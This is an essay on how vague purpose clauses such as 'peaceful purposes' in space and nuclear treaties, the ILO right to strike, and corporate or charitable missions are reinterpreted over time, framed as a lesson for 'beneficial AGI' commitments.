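# How Vague Purpose Clauses in Treaties and Charters Are Reinterpreted, and What This Implies for "Beneficial AGI" Commitments

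## What a purpose clause is and who decides what it means

Article 118 of the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war requires states to ensure that their prisoners are "released and repatriated without delay after the cessation of active hostilities". The states that wrote the article deliberately left out the prisoner's own wishes, since a captor could use them as an excuse for delay. The International Committee of the Red Cross, however, has always refused to take part in repatriations unless it can find out for itself whether each prisoner wants to go, and the states it has worked with have accepted that condition. By 2004 the British military manual included a policy that prisoners should not be sent back against their will. The wording of Article 118 has not changed. In its 2018 commentary on treaty practice, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, thought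 the practice suggested that the duty to repatriate is not absolute, but it did not read the article as a ban on forced return.

Purpose clauses are probably the phrases in treaties, charters and company founding documents that are most open to this kind of change. A purpose clause says what an activity or a body is for, without listing the acts it permits or forbids. "Peaceful purposes" in space law is one example, and OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity is another. A rule that lists forbidden acts leaves much less to argue about. For example, the San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua but runs for some 140 kilometres along the Costa Rican bank. According to the International Court of Justice (2009), which heard a dispute between the two countries, an 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate there "for the purposes of commerce". In 1888 US President Grover Cleveland,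 acting as arbitrator, ruled that Costa Rica could not send vessels of war. A Nicaraguan officer can apply Cleveland's ruling by looking at the ship, but has to decide what commerce is to apply the treaty's phrase.

The phrase still has meaning. In the Court's view, stating the purpose of a right excludes, in principle, every other purpose, so the dispute is over what the stated purpose covers.

Drafters usually know that such words are vague and choose them for a reason, often because the negotiators disagree. Convention No. 87 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency run jointly by governments, employers and workers, has protected freedom of association since 1948 but does not mention strikes. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), an advisory opinion, traces how strikes came to be left out. An American union federation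 had wanted governments to consider how far they protected the right to strike, but the questionnaire later sent to governments raised strikes only in connection with public officials. The Netherlands replied that the convention should not deal with strikes at all, and Norway wanted the subject kept strictly apart. The ILO's secretariat then left strikes out of the draft. The Court could not tell what the drafters had intended about strikes in general, and concluded that they had left the question open.

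Silence of this kind also helps to collect signatures, because each government can keep its own reading. Negotiators writing for an unlimited term cannot list activities that do not exist yet, so they use general words and rely on later readers to decide what those words cover. This can lead to disputes decades later, as it did when employers' representatives began to challenge the pro-strike reading in 1989. In 2012 the dispute stopped an ILO committee from examining any cases of non-compliance, and the Court settled the basic question only in May 2026, 78 years after the convention was adopted.

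### The Vienna Convention rules

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* set out the rules for interpreting treaties. Courts treat these rules as customary law, so they also apply to older treaties and to states that never joined the Convention. The strike opinion applies the rules one at a time, so it is a useful example.

An interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith. Convention No. 87 gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", but defines neither word. The Court found that a strike can be an activity in the ordinary sense, and refused to infer that strikes were excluded merely because the word "strike" does not appear.

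The next step is context, which includes the rest of the text, the preamble, the annexes and any side agreements made when the parties concluded the treaty. At this step the Court looked at the limits the drafters wrote down. Organisations must respect the law of the land, and national law decides how far the guarantees cover soldiers and police, but neither limit excludes strikes.

Then the interpreter considers the treaty's object and purpose. The Court took this to be freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions, and strikes are one of workers' main tools for improving them. This step usually helps to settle an unclear word, but it helps less with a purpose clause, where the unclear word is itself the statement of purpose.

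After the text, interpreters applying Article 31 consider what the parties later agreed and did. A subsequent agreement is one between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it, and there was none about strikes. Subsequent practice is what the parties do under the treaty after they make it, and it carries full weight only if it establishes that they agree on the meaning. A significant majority of the states in Convention No. 87 had accepted the right to strike, but others had objected over the years, and four (Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland) opposed it before the Court. Because of this opposition, the Court found no agreement by practice. Other international law binding the parties also counts, and here it helped the workers' side. One of the two UN human rights covenants of 1966 expressly protects the right to strike, and only eight parties to Convention No.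 87 are not also parties to that covenant.

Article 32 adds supplementary means, chiefly the drafting history. An interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning already reached, or to find one where Article 31 leaves the text obscure or produces an absurd result. The drafting history of Convention No. 87 was inconclusive. The Court did use the practice of the majority, which had failed to prove agreement, to confirm its reading, along with the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, to which it said it could give "great weight". The judges held by ten votes to four that the Convention protects the right to strike, as UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reported, but they did not define the scope of that right.

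Lawyers insist that the steps of interpretation form one combined operation and that no step automatically overrides another. The rules therefore constrain arguments about meaning more than they settle them. Two competent readers can follow every step and still disagree, especially about a word like "benefit".

### Who does the interpreting

Few clauses reach a court. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012) point out in the commentary *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* that nobody can apply a legal rule without some understanding of its scope. A foreign ministry that approves a satellite or a fishing permit has already interpreted the relevant treaty, even if it writes nothing down.

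An outside ruling usually depends on the consent of the state that might lose. In 2001 Nicaragua stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about treaties as old as the 1858 one. It then agreed to suspend this restriction for three years if Costa Rica did not sue during that time. Costa Rica filed its case within days of the three years ending, and Nicaragua did not object. If Nicaragua had kept the restriction, its own reading of "commerce" might well have prevailed.

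A clause is self-judging when the party it binds decides how it applies. Some clauses are self-judging by their wording, such as security exceptions that cover whatever a state "considers necessary". Many more are self-judging because they have no reviewing body, meaning a court, regulator, committee or panel that can overrule the bound party.

Where the parties judge for themselves, the states that are able to act have an advantage, partly because of the law of subsequent practice. Practice means conduct in applying the treaty, and on a treaty about deep-sea mining or spaceflight, only a handful of states have any conduct to show, while the rest can offer statements. Under the Commission's conclusions, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), the number of parties that must actively take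 part may vary, and silence may count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. In the 1962 Preah Vihear temple case, the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted the boundary on a French map by failing to protest, and did not decide whether the map matched the watershed line in the treaty.

Weaker states do have an easy remedy, which is to object. The strike opinion shows how few objectors it takes to stop a practice from counting as the agreement of all parties. But an objection only denies the practice its full legal weight. The practice can continue, and it can still be used to interpret the treaty under Article 32. A government also has to notice the practice, and care enough to protest, before its silence starts to look like consent.

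### When a change of meaning is legitimate

The original meaning is not always the right one, and the San Juan case is the clearest authority for this. The Spanish text of 1858, the only authoritative one, allows navigation "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated this as "with articles of trade", which would have covered only cargo. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce" and interpreted commerce broadly to include tourism, contact between riverside villages and visits by officials who provide health care, schooling and security.

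The Court rejected both positions. It decided that "objetos" meant purposes, mainly because the rest of the sentence made no sense under Nicaragua's reading. An 1857 peace treaty that the two countries signed but never brought into force had used "artículos de comercio" for goods, which suggested that the change of word was deliberate. Both governments had also used "for the purposes of commerce" in the English translations they gave Cleveland.

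The remaining dispute was over the meaning of "comercio". Nicaragua argued that the word meant trade in goods in 1858, and that only this meaning was faithful to the drafters. The Court presumed that when parties use a generic term whose meaning they must have known was likely to change, in a treaty meant to last for a very long time, they intend that meaning to evolve. Because "comercio" is generic and the right is perpetual, the Court applied the word's present meaning. Carrying tourists for more than a token price therefore counts as commerce, but a government vessel's official business does not.

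The presumption can be criticised. The Court attributed to the negotiators of 1858 an intention that permits updating, though nobody produced evidence that they had thought about the matter. In earlier cases it had kept to original meanings, for example that of the word "dispute" in an 1836 treaty concerning Morocco. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic accused the Court of confusion about what interpretation is, in a critique that Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) summarised. Still, the process counts strongly in favour of the change, because a body independent of both states heard each of them, gave reasons tied to the text, and produced a reading that neither had asked for.

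### Telling drift from other changes

Reinterpretation changes what people take a text to require without changing its words. In an amendment, the parties agree to change the words, or at least the obligations. In a breach, a party does what the text forbids on any fair reading. A state that withdraws leaves the treaty, and usually has to give notice first.

The hardest distinction to maintain is between interpreting a treaty and amending it. In the 1960s the International Law Commission proposed an article allowing parties to modify a treaty through practice alone. The conference that adopted the Vienna Convention deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Courts have since mostly avoided saying that practice modified a treaty, preferring to presume that the parties were interpreting it. They give the parties wide room to do so, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.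 One effect is that a government can often use practice to make changes, without a vote at home, that it could not easily make by amendment.

Drift is the step-by-step reinterpretation of a clause towards what the party it binds already wants to do. As a working test, a reinterpretation is drift only if it meets two conditions. First, the bound party's own conduct or statements must have moved the meaning towards something it already wanted. Second, no one independent of that party, whether a reviewing body or the people the clause protects, endorsed the change with a real chance to refuse it. Silence from states that had no practical way to refuse counts for little as endorsement here, whatever weight it has under Article 31.

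By this test, "comercio" did not drift, since Nicaragua was the bound party and lost most of the argument. The right to strike did not drift either. Its meaning changed in small steps over decades, but the states were the bound parties, and the supervisory bodies pushed the new reading against the wishes of some of them. Employers had a different complaint, that the supervisors had no authority to interpret the convention at all. The prisoner-of-war case is harder because the new reading relieves captors of part of their duty, but the pressure for it came from the Red Cross, which had nothing to gain. Drift describes how a meaning changed, so a reading that drifted may still be defensible.

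### Companies and charities

A treaty's parties both write it and enforce it, but the people named in a company's or a charity's purposes usually do neither. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with a state. In Delaware, the usual home of large American companies, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The law gives directors broad protection if a decision is informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders have standing, the legal right to sue, to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth 2 million dollars if that is less. The board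 and a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily rewrite the stated benefit. A court can therefore hear a dispute about a PBC's purpose, as it seldom can between states, but members of the public cannot bring the case, and the shareholders who can may prefer a looser reading.

A charity has no owners. Its board can usually amend its purposes for the future, though assets it already holds generally remain tied to the old ones. The main enforcer is the state attorney general, who acts for the public. It is less clear whether a donor can also sue. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, recently sued, claiming that its leaders had betrayed a charitable trust when they restructured the organization. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) lists the existence of any such trust among the questions at the trial. OpenAI's side replied that the money had come without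 conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026). The advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that this left open whether donors to nonprofit AI laboratories can challenge such conversions. California's attorney general, by contrast, had obtained safety conditions when approving the restructuring.

### Five questions

Because who can object varies in this way, it is useful to ask the same questions about every purpose clause, whatever kind of document it is in.

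1. What did the text say, and which words did the drafters leave undefined?
2. Who preferred which reading, and what did each side stand to gain from it?
3. Who could overrule the bound party's reading, and did anyone with standing ask them to?
4. What changed, in the accepted meaning or in what people actually did?
5. What held, and did it hold because of the wording, because of a reviewing body, or only because nobody yet had a reason to push against it?

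## "Peaceful purposes" in outer space

In January 1957, nine months before the first satellite reached orbit, American diplomats at the United Nations proposed an inspection system to ensure that countries used outer space only for peaceful and scientific purposes. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October. Six days later Henry Cabot Lodge, the US representative to the UN, repeated the offer and said that his government would not wait for agreement on other disarmament questions. Grunert (2021), in *The "Peaceful Use" of Outer Space?*, considers the offer sincere. It also suited the United States, because the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead and would have given up more.

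Nobody defined "peaceful", probably because everyone seemed to agree on what it meant. Persoz (2023), in *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation*, found in UN and disarmament records that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Canada and the Soviet Union all used the word as a synonym for non-military. In a January 1958 letter, President Eisenhower asked the Soviet premier to agree that space should be used only for peaceful purposes, and complained that both countries were testing military missiles there.

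The Soviet government accepted the idea conditionally. Its agenda item for the 1958 General Assembly, printed in the United Nations' *Question of the peaceful use of outer space*, combined a ban on military uses of space with the elimination of foreign military bases, which would mainly have disadvantaged the United States. The two sides never agreed on the bases. In December 1958 the Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution recognising a "common aim" that space should be used for peaceful purposes only.

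In July 1958, the U.S. Congress declared it national policy, in the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, to use space for "peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind". The next subsection made the Department of Defense responsible for space work on weapons systems, military operations and national defence. The wording does not settle whether Congress considered defence a peaceful purpose or meant the first subsection as a general aspiration. When Congress restated the law in the *National Aeronautics and Space Act* (2010), it kept the declaration but changed "mankind" to "humankind".

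### How the American reading changed

The United States wanted to use satellites to photograph Soviet missile sites. In December 1959 the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1959) listed planned satellites for military communications, navigation, mapping and warning of missile attack. Declassified excerpts of the policy, published as *NSC 5918* (1959), include an instruction to use reconnaissance satellites "as soon as reasonably practicable". Officials were to find ways to "minimize or counteract" likely bad reactions abroad to military uses, and to study an international system for keeping space peaceful.

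Grunert quotes another instruction from the 1959 policy, to study the expression "peaceful uses of outer space" with the aim of defining it in the way that would best serve American interests. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because governments seldom write down that they are looking for a convenient definition. Internally, the administration still used the older sense, which separated peaceful purposes from military ones. A top-secret revision of security policy, which the Council's executive secretary circulated as the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, called for space cooperation "for peaceful purposes, and with selected allies for military purposes".

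The first successful American spy satellite flew in 1960. On 3 December 1962 Senator Albert Gore Sr. stated the American position publicly, telling the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security, that "peaceful" meant "non-aggressive and beneficial". He said that until general disarmament was achieved, the test of any space activity should be whether it complied with the UN Charter, since there was "no workable dividing-line between military and non-military uses of space". An American delegate repeated the definition in 1965 but left out "beneficial".

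Persoz found only these two explicit statements before the 1967 treaty, both made in specialised meetings. Meanwhile, American leaders kept speaking in general terms about peace in space. In Persoz's view, this discretion let the United States avoid an open argument in which other governments might have reaffirmed the stricter meaning.

At least one delegate noticed the change. A day after Gore's speech, the Hungarian delegate complained of up to twenty American launches of reconnaissance satellites. His remarks are in the United Nations' *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1962). He also made the good legal point that the states that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 had reserved the continent for peaceful purposes although they knew that the UN Charter already applied there. The clause would have been redundant if "peaceful" meant only obeying the Charter.

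### Why the Soviet objection to spy satellites faded

Non-aligned countries such as India and Egypt wanted no military uses of space at all. The Soviet objection was narrower and mainly concerned espionage. The Soviet Union's 1962 draft of basic principles for space described collecting intelligence by satellite as incompatible with mankind's objectives there. In the dispute that followed, each side's argument depended on trusting that side. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*, the United States defended watching a closed society for preparations for war as self-defence. Soviet lawyers replied that since their country would never start a war, any system for watching it must be meant for an attack.

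In December 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its proposed ban on spying as part of a compromise, and the Assembly unanimously adopted a Declaration of Legal Principles that mentions peaceful purposes only in its preamble. The objection to spying continued less directly for at least two more years, according to *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee* (Hand, 1965), a US Air Force colonel's report on UN negotiations. A Soviet draft on the rescue of astronauts would have required states to return only crews and craft launched "in accordance with" the Declaration. A Hungarian draft set stricter liability for damage from "unlawful" space activity. Hand feared that accepting either phrase would concede that some US flights were illegal.

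Hand wrote that the State Department was tempted to sign and rely on its own interpretation. He advised against this, arguing that an agreement whose words the parties understand differently "is not an agreement". He wanted the Defense Department to insist on a right to use space for "nonaggressive military purposes". The report also records that the superpowers were already cooperating on the larger question of whether to limit space to non-military uses. When India and other neutral states tried to impose this limit in 1964, the American and Soviet delegates both said that the matter belonged in disarmament talks.

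The objection most likely faded because the Soviet Union had been flying its own photographic reconnaissance satellites since 1962, and a ban would have applied to those too. Satellites then became useful to both sides for verifying arms control. In the strategic arms agreements of 1972, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, a phrase that covers satellites. Persoz adds that early-warning satellites gave each side about half an hour's notice of a nuclear attack, which made a surprise strike less attractive.

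The best defence of the American reading on its merits is that if reconnaissance made war less likely, countries without satellites gained too. Those countries had still lost the argument, because no space power still wanted a strict rule.

### What Article IV covers

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was the first binding agreement devoted to space. The two paragraphs of its Article IV apply to different places, and much of the confusion about "peaceful purposes" comes from conflating them.

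The first paragraph commits states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. It does not use the word "peaceful". The second paragraph requires states to use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It bans military bases, installations and fortifications there, as well as military manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon. States may still use military personnel for scientific research "or for any other peaceful purposes", and may use any equipment needed for peaceful exploration.

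| | Orbits and empty space | Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Ban on placing or stationing them | Ban on installing or stationing them |
| Conventional weapons | No ban in Article IV | Ban on testing them |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | No ban in Article IV | Ban |
| "Peaceful purposes" | Preamble only | Binding rule |
| UN Charter, including the ban on force | Applies (Article III) | Applies (Article III) |

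Spy satellites and satellites armed with conventional missiles are therefore consistent with Article IV. Even the rule on nuclear weapons has a gap. In the 1960s the Soviet Union developed a system to send a warhead partway around an orbit and then bring it down. Sanchez Aguirre (2021), in *The Legitimacy of the U.S. Space Force under the Outer Space Treaty*, reports the widely accepted view that "in orbit" means a full orbit, under which the ban does not cover such a weapon.

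The negotiators knowingly left orbits out. By 1964 ten delegations had asked for a binding rule that would keep all of space for peaceful purposes, and Egypt had done so on behalf of the non-aligned movement. Argentina and India proposed such a rule again during the treaty negotiations of 1966, but both proposals failed. The Soviet and American drafts each confined the rule to celestial bodies. Persoz explains this choice by the race to the Moon, in which neither government knew who would land first and each therefore had a reason to restrict what the winner could do. Many states without space programmes supported the result because it put at least some limits on the superpowers.

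They also knew that the meaning of "peaceful" was in dispute. Hungary asked for a definition because "some authorities in the United States" took the word to mean non-aggressive, and the Indian delegate regretted hearing the same reading. The Soviet Union, France and Belgium described the second paragraph as a ban on military use. The American delegates did not repeat their definition on the record, and said they wanted to follow the Antarctic Treaty. The governments then signed the treaty without defining the word.

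### The case for each reading

The drafting history favours the non-military reading. Almost every government used "peaceful" to mean "non-military" in 1957 and 1958, and most still did in 1966. The text also supports this reading. Article III already requires states to obey the UN Charter everywhere in space, so if "peaceful" meant only "not in breach of the Charter", the words "exclusively for peaceful purposes" in the second paragraph of Article IV would add nothing on the Moon. The permission to use military personnel fits too, because it looks like an exception to a general ban. *The Common Interest in the Exploration, Use and Exploitation of Outer Space* (Christol, 1985) quotes a Soviet commentary that describes Article IV as the partial demilitarisation of space and the total demilitarisation of celestial bodies.

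Supporters of the non-aggressive reading argue that military and civilian technology are hard to separate. A weather satellite, for example, helps both farmers and bomber crews. They also argue that a state may prepare to defend itself, since Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence. Sanchez Aguirre takes the permission for military personnel as a sign that military activity as such is acceptable. The list of bans can also support this reading, since there would be little need to forbid bases and manoeuvres by name if "peaceful" already excluded everything military. By the mid-1980s Christol described the non-aggressive reading as the prevailing view, though not a unanimous one.

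Supporters of reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" rely mainly on subsequent practice, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Under the Vienna Convention, practice counts when states are applying the treaty. States have operated military satellites for decades, but in orbit, where the second paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not apply. No state has yet tried to use the Moon for military ends, so the only remaining evidence is a series of statements.

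The clearest reinterpretation came from France, which had welcomed a "prohibition of militarization" in 1966. In January 1980 it signed the Moon Agreement, a later treaty that few states have ratified, and declared that the agreement's clause on peaceful use only reaffirmed the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. No state objected. Persoz warns against treating this silence as consent, because few governments had any space capability and those still interested in the agreement were arguing about mining.

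### Military users of civilian satellites

The same question came up in the international organisations that ran the first commercial communications satellites. *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/ "Peaceful Uses"* (Gantt, 2003) compares their founding agreements.

Intelsat, whose permanent agreement took effect in 1973, carried telephone, telegraph and television signals between countries. The agreement does not contain the phrase "peaceful purposes". It barred military use only of "specialized" services, a minor category. Armed forces used the ordinary public service like other customers, and the operators could not in practice tell government traffic from private traffic. Eutelsat, Intelsat's European counterpart, had a similar clause.

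Inmarsat is the harder case. Governments set it up to provide communications to ships, and navies used it even though its convention required it to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes". Gantt concludes that all three organisations operated under the non-aggressive reading. But Intelsat's practice is weak evidence of what the phrase means, because its agreement did not contain it, and its drafters evidently used "military purposes" when they wanted to exclude military use. Inmarsat's practice is relevant, but Gantt says only that it could suggest a non-aggressive reading. Each member government was responsible for the conduct of its own national operator, so a navy's use of the system was reviewed by its own government.

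When Inmarsat became a private company in 1999, governments kept its duty to act for peaceful purposes among the principles that a small intergovernmental body oversees. The company continued to sell services to armed forces.

Near the end of negotiations over the International Space Station agreement in 1988, the partners could not agree on what "peaceful purposes" meant, so they let each partner decide for the modules it supplied. The United States, for example, determines whether an activity in its own laboratory is peaceful. Because the partners kept their different interpretations, the same experiment could be lawful in one module and unlawful in another.

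### The Space Force and weapons in orbit

According to Grunert, a lawyer in the US Air Force, every American administration since Jimmy Carter's has published a space policy that commits to peaceful purposes and states that these include national security. Carter's 1978 policy allowed "military and intelligence-related activities", and by December 2020 the definition included the right of self-defence. Grunert writes that the definition is so broad that it provides no meaningful constraint. Congress created the Space Force as a separate military service in December 2019, and the service's first doctrine document acknowledges that the use of space is for peaceful purposes.

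Other space powers have moved in the same direction. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007. Many governments condemned the test, but seldom on legal grounds. Kilibarda (2015), in *The Militarization of Outer Space and the Liability Convention*, quotes a British spokesperson who was worried about debris but did not believe the test broke international law. In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space. More than 50 states attended the meetings that prepared it, where participants took "peaceful" to include non-aggressive military uses. In 1966, the Soviet Union had said the same word ruled out military use.

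The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was more specific, and it kept missile interceptors out of orbit for thirty years. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to develop, test or deploy space-based systems for shooting down missiles. The Reagan administration still tried to reinterpret the treaty in 1985, arguing that it allowed work on space-based systems using new technologies. The Senate resisted, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the strict reading. To end the ban, the United States eventually had to give notice and withdraw from the treaty, which it did in 2002.

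In January 2025 President Trump ordered a plan for a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors based in orbit. By the end of that year the Space Force had awarded contracts for prototypes. Interceptors that destroy their targets by collision are not weapons of mass destruction, so Article IV does not ban them from orbit, and American officials can describe the system as defensive and therefore peaceful.

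The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has held better, though it is under strain. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. The United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. A Russian counter-proposal against weapons of any kind in space failed the following month.

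The next dispute may be over the meaning of "non-aggressive". Wiggins (2024), in *False start*, a thesis on military space law, expects state practice to make even offensive uses of space acceptable. Persoz points to a 2019 French strategy that foresaw using lasers to protect French satellites from craft that come too close. A close approach is not normally an armed attack, so using lasers in response would stretch self-defence and widen the range of acts that count as peaceful.

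### Antarctica

American delegates named the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve governments signed in 1959, as their model for space. Under Article I, states may use Antarctica "for peaceful purposes only". The article also prohibits "any measures of a military nature", with bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. The negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty kept the examples but left out the general ban, which would have settled the meaning of "peaceful".

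The Antarctic Treaty, like the later Outer Space Treaty, allows military personnel and equipment to be used for science and other peaceful purposes. Navies and air forces have supplied Antarctic stations ever since without loosening the rule, because the treaty's general ban on military measures makes clear that this permission is an exception.

The Antarctic Treaty also has a strong inspection system. The governments with decision-making rights can appoint observers, who have complete freedom of access at any time to all areas, including stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are unloading. They have used this right regularly. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states visit each other's stations on the Moon, but only reciprocally and with advance notice, and it gives no right to inspect satellites.

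The wording's contribution is less clear. Antarctica has had little military value since 1959, while orbits have had a great deal, so states have never had the incentive to reinterpret the Antarctic clause that reconnaissance gave them for the space clause. The Moon may be a fairer comparison, but neither text has been seriously tested there.

### Japan

Japan adopted a strict reading of "peaceful purposes" that later came under pressure. In May 1969 the lower house of its parliament, the Diet, resolved that the country should limit the development and use of space to peaceful purposes. Ministers explained that this meant non-military, which was stricter than both the American reading and the treaty's rules on orbits. The law that created the national space agency that year contained a similar limit. The resolution was not a statute and no court enforced it, but opposition members could ask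 ministers what it allowed, and the answers went on the record.

The Japanese government loosened its non-military reading of "peaceful purposes" in stages. In 1985 it wanted naval vessels of the Self-Defense Forces to receive signals from an American military communications satellite, so it announced that the forces could use satellites of a kind already in general use, and others with similar functions. "Peaceful" still officially meant non-military, but the forces' use of a satellite no longer counted as military if civilians used the same sort of service.

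In August 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan, and within months the Japanese government decided to build reconnaissance satellites. It called them information-gathering satellites, placed them under the Cabinet instead of the defence agency, and gave them disaster relief as a second task. The 1985 rule still limited their cameras to roughly the quality that commercial satellites already offered. The first two were launched in 2003.

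In 2008 Japan's Diet passed the Basic Space Law with support from both government and opposition parties. The law requires space development to respect the treaties and the pacifism of the constitution, and also to contribute to national security. In 2012 the Diet removed the peaceful-purposes restriction from the law governing the space agency, and in 2017 Japan launched its first dedicated military communications satellite.

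The 1985 and 1998 steps fit the definition of drift, because the government moved the meaning towards what it wanted without approval from an independent body. The 2008 law was closer to an amendment, because the parliament that had set the limit in its resolution 39 years earlier debated and passed a new text. Japan therefore ended up with much the same rule as the United States, but its legislature had chosen it publicly.

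### The European Space Agency

The 1975 convention of the European Space Agency (ESA) still has its original purpose clause, under which ESA is to promote cooperation in space research and technology among European states "for exclusively peaceful purposes". For many years ESA avoided openly military projects, partly because its members included neutral countries such as Switzerland and Sweden. It relaxed this practice before it changed its policy. ESA developed the Galileo navigation satellites for the European Union, which carry an encrypted service for government users, including armed forces where their governments allow it.

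In November 2025, ministers from the European Space Agency's member states agreed a record budget of 22.1 billion euros in Bremen. They gave the agency an explicit role in security and defence and backed European Resilience from Space, a programme to combine observation, navigation and communications for civilian and security users. They did not amend the agency's convention, a step that would have required acceptance by every member state. The official position is that the work remains peaceful because it is not aggressive.

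This is a borderline case under the working test used so far. The member states wrote the convention, fund the agency and interpret its purposes together. Any government, including a neutral one, could refuse to fund the new programme, but that would not stop the others from changing what the convention's words mean.

### Whether anything drifted

One could argue that the American reading of "peaceful purposes" involved no drift, because the binding phrase covers only celestial bodies and so never applied to military satellites. Grunert takes this view of the law, and it is probably correct about the obligation itself. Sanchez Aguirre and Kilibarda both consider a wider reading, in which the preamble and the treaty's other articles extend the peaceful-purposes rule to all of space. But that reading makes it hard to explain why the negotiators wrote a separate rule for the Moon, or why India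 and Argentina needed to propose covering orbits and failed.

The argument is weaker evidence of what the word means, however. If the superpowers had understood "peaceful" to mean only non-aggressive, they would have given up nothing by extending the rule to orbits, since Article III already applied the Charter there. They refused, and Persoz infers that they saw too great a risk that the word would be read as non-military. An American lawyer could reply that they were only following Hand's advice to avoid words that opponents might twist, but the lawyer would still be conceding that much of the world understood "peaceful" to mean non-military.

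Between 1957 and 1965, the United States changed what it meant by "peaceful purposes", a public commitment that did not yet bind it. After 1967, the treaty's binding words about the Moon also lost their stricter meaning as France, Russia and China accepted the American view. This second change is the better candidate for drift. The treaty has no reviewing body, and the governments that adopted the looser reading were the ones that gained freedom from it.

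However, the states at the meetings before 2008 could have insisted on the older meaning and did not. Persoz would discount such agreement, arguing that states adopted the permissive reading out of fear of falling behind and that good faith requires more. This fairly describes their motives, but the Vienna Convention does not expressly require interpreters to ignore practice prompted by fear, and doing so would exclude a great deal of state practice.

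The practical loss has been small so far, because the listed bans on bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres apply however "peaceful" is read. The word matters for activities the list leaves out. For example, a civilian relay station on the Moon might also carry military messages, as Intelsat's satellites did. This would breach the treaty under the 1958 reading but would be lawful under the reading most space powers now share. No court or committee has the power to choose between the two readings unless the states concerned agree to ask it.

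## "Peaceful purposes" in nuclear agreements

American officials loosened the meaning of "peaceful purposes" when applied to space to protect satellites the United States was already building. In nuclear trade, India stretched the phrase as a poor country buying foreign equipment, and its suppliers, Canada and the United States, objected.

The dispute centred on CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. It ran on natural uranium, some of which turns into plutonium as the reactor operates. Chemists can separate this plutonium from the spent fuel for use in a bomb. The reactor also needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons enough to keep the reaction going.

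### What India promised

On 28 April 1956, Canada agreed to provide India with the CIRUS reactor as aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development scheme. Canada paid the external costs of design and manufacture, and India provided the site, labour and local materials (*CIRUS Reactor*, 1956). India undertook that "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" would serve "peaceful purposes only". According to Rubinoff's *Canada's Re-engagement with India* (2002), Canada had pressed the technology on a reluctant New Delhi, and the Canadian cabinet barely discussed the proposal. Canadian officials assumed that because both governments opposed nuclear weapons, they would follow similar policies.

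The United States supplied the heavy water. According to its minutes, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, approved 11 tons on top of an earlier 10, at 28 dollars a pound, and found the sale to be in the interest of national security. The contract limited the water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", a clause that the State Department (1970) later quoted in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi. Some American documents date the contract to 1960, but 1956 fits the minutes, which also discuss the 1957 budget.

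Canada's clause was broader because it covered the reactor's products, and therefore the plutonium. The American contract mentioned only the water, so Washington had to argue that the promise extended to plutonium made using it. Neither agreement provided for inspections to check what India did with the plutonium. Under a separate arrangement for Canadian fuel, India's own atomic energy commission kept the records, and Canada could ask for a joint audit.

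### Why an explosion could count as peaceful

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare to put nuclear explosives to civilian use. Its engineers considered blasting a harbour in Alaska and a new canal across Central America. In July 1962 they exploded a 104-kiloton device under the Nevada desert, which displaced about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater about 390 metres wide. They later tried to release natural gas by fracturing rock. The last of Plowshare's 27 tests took place in May 1973, a year before India's test. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred such explosions by 1988.

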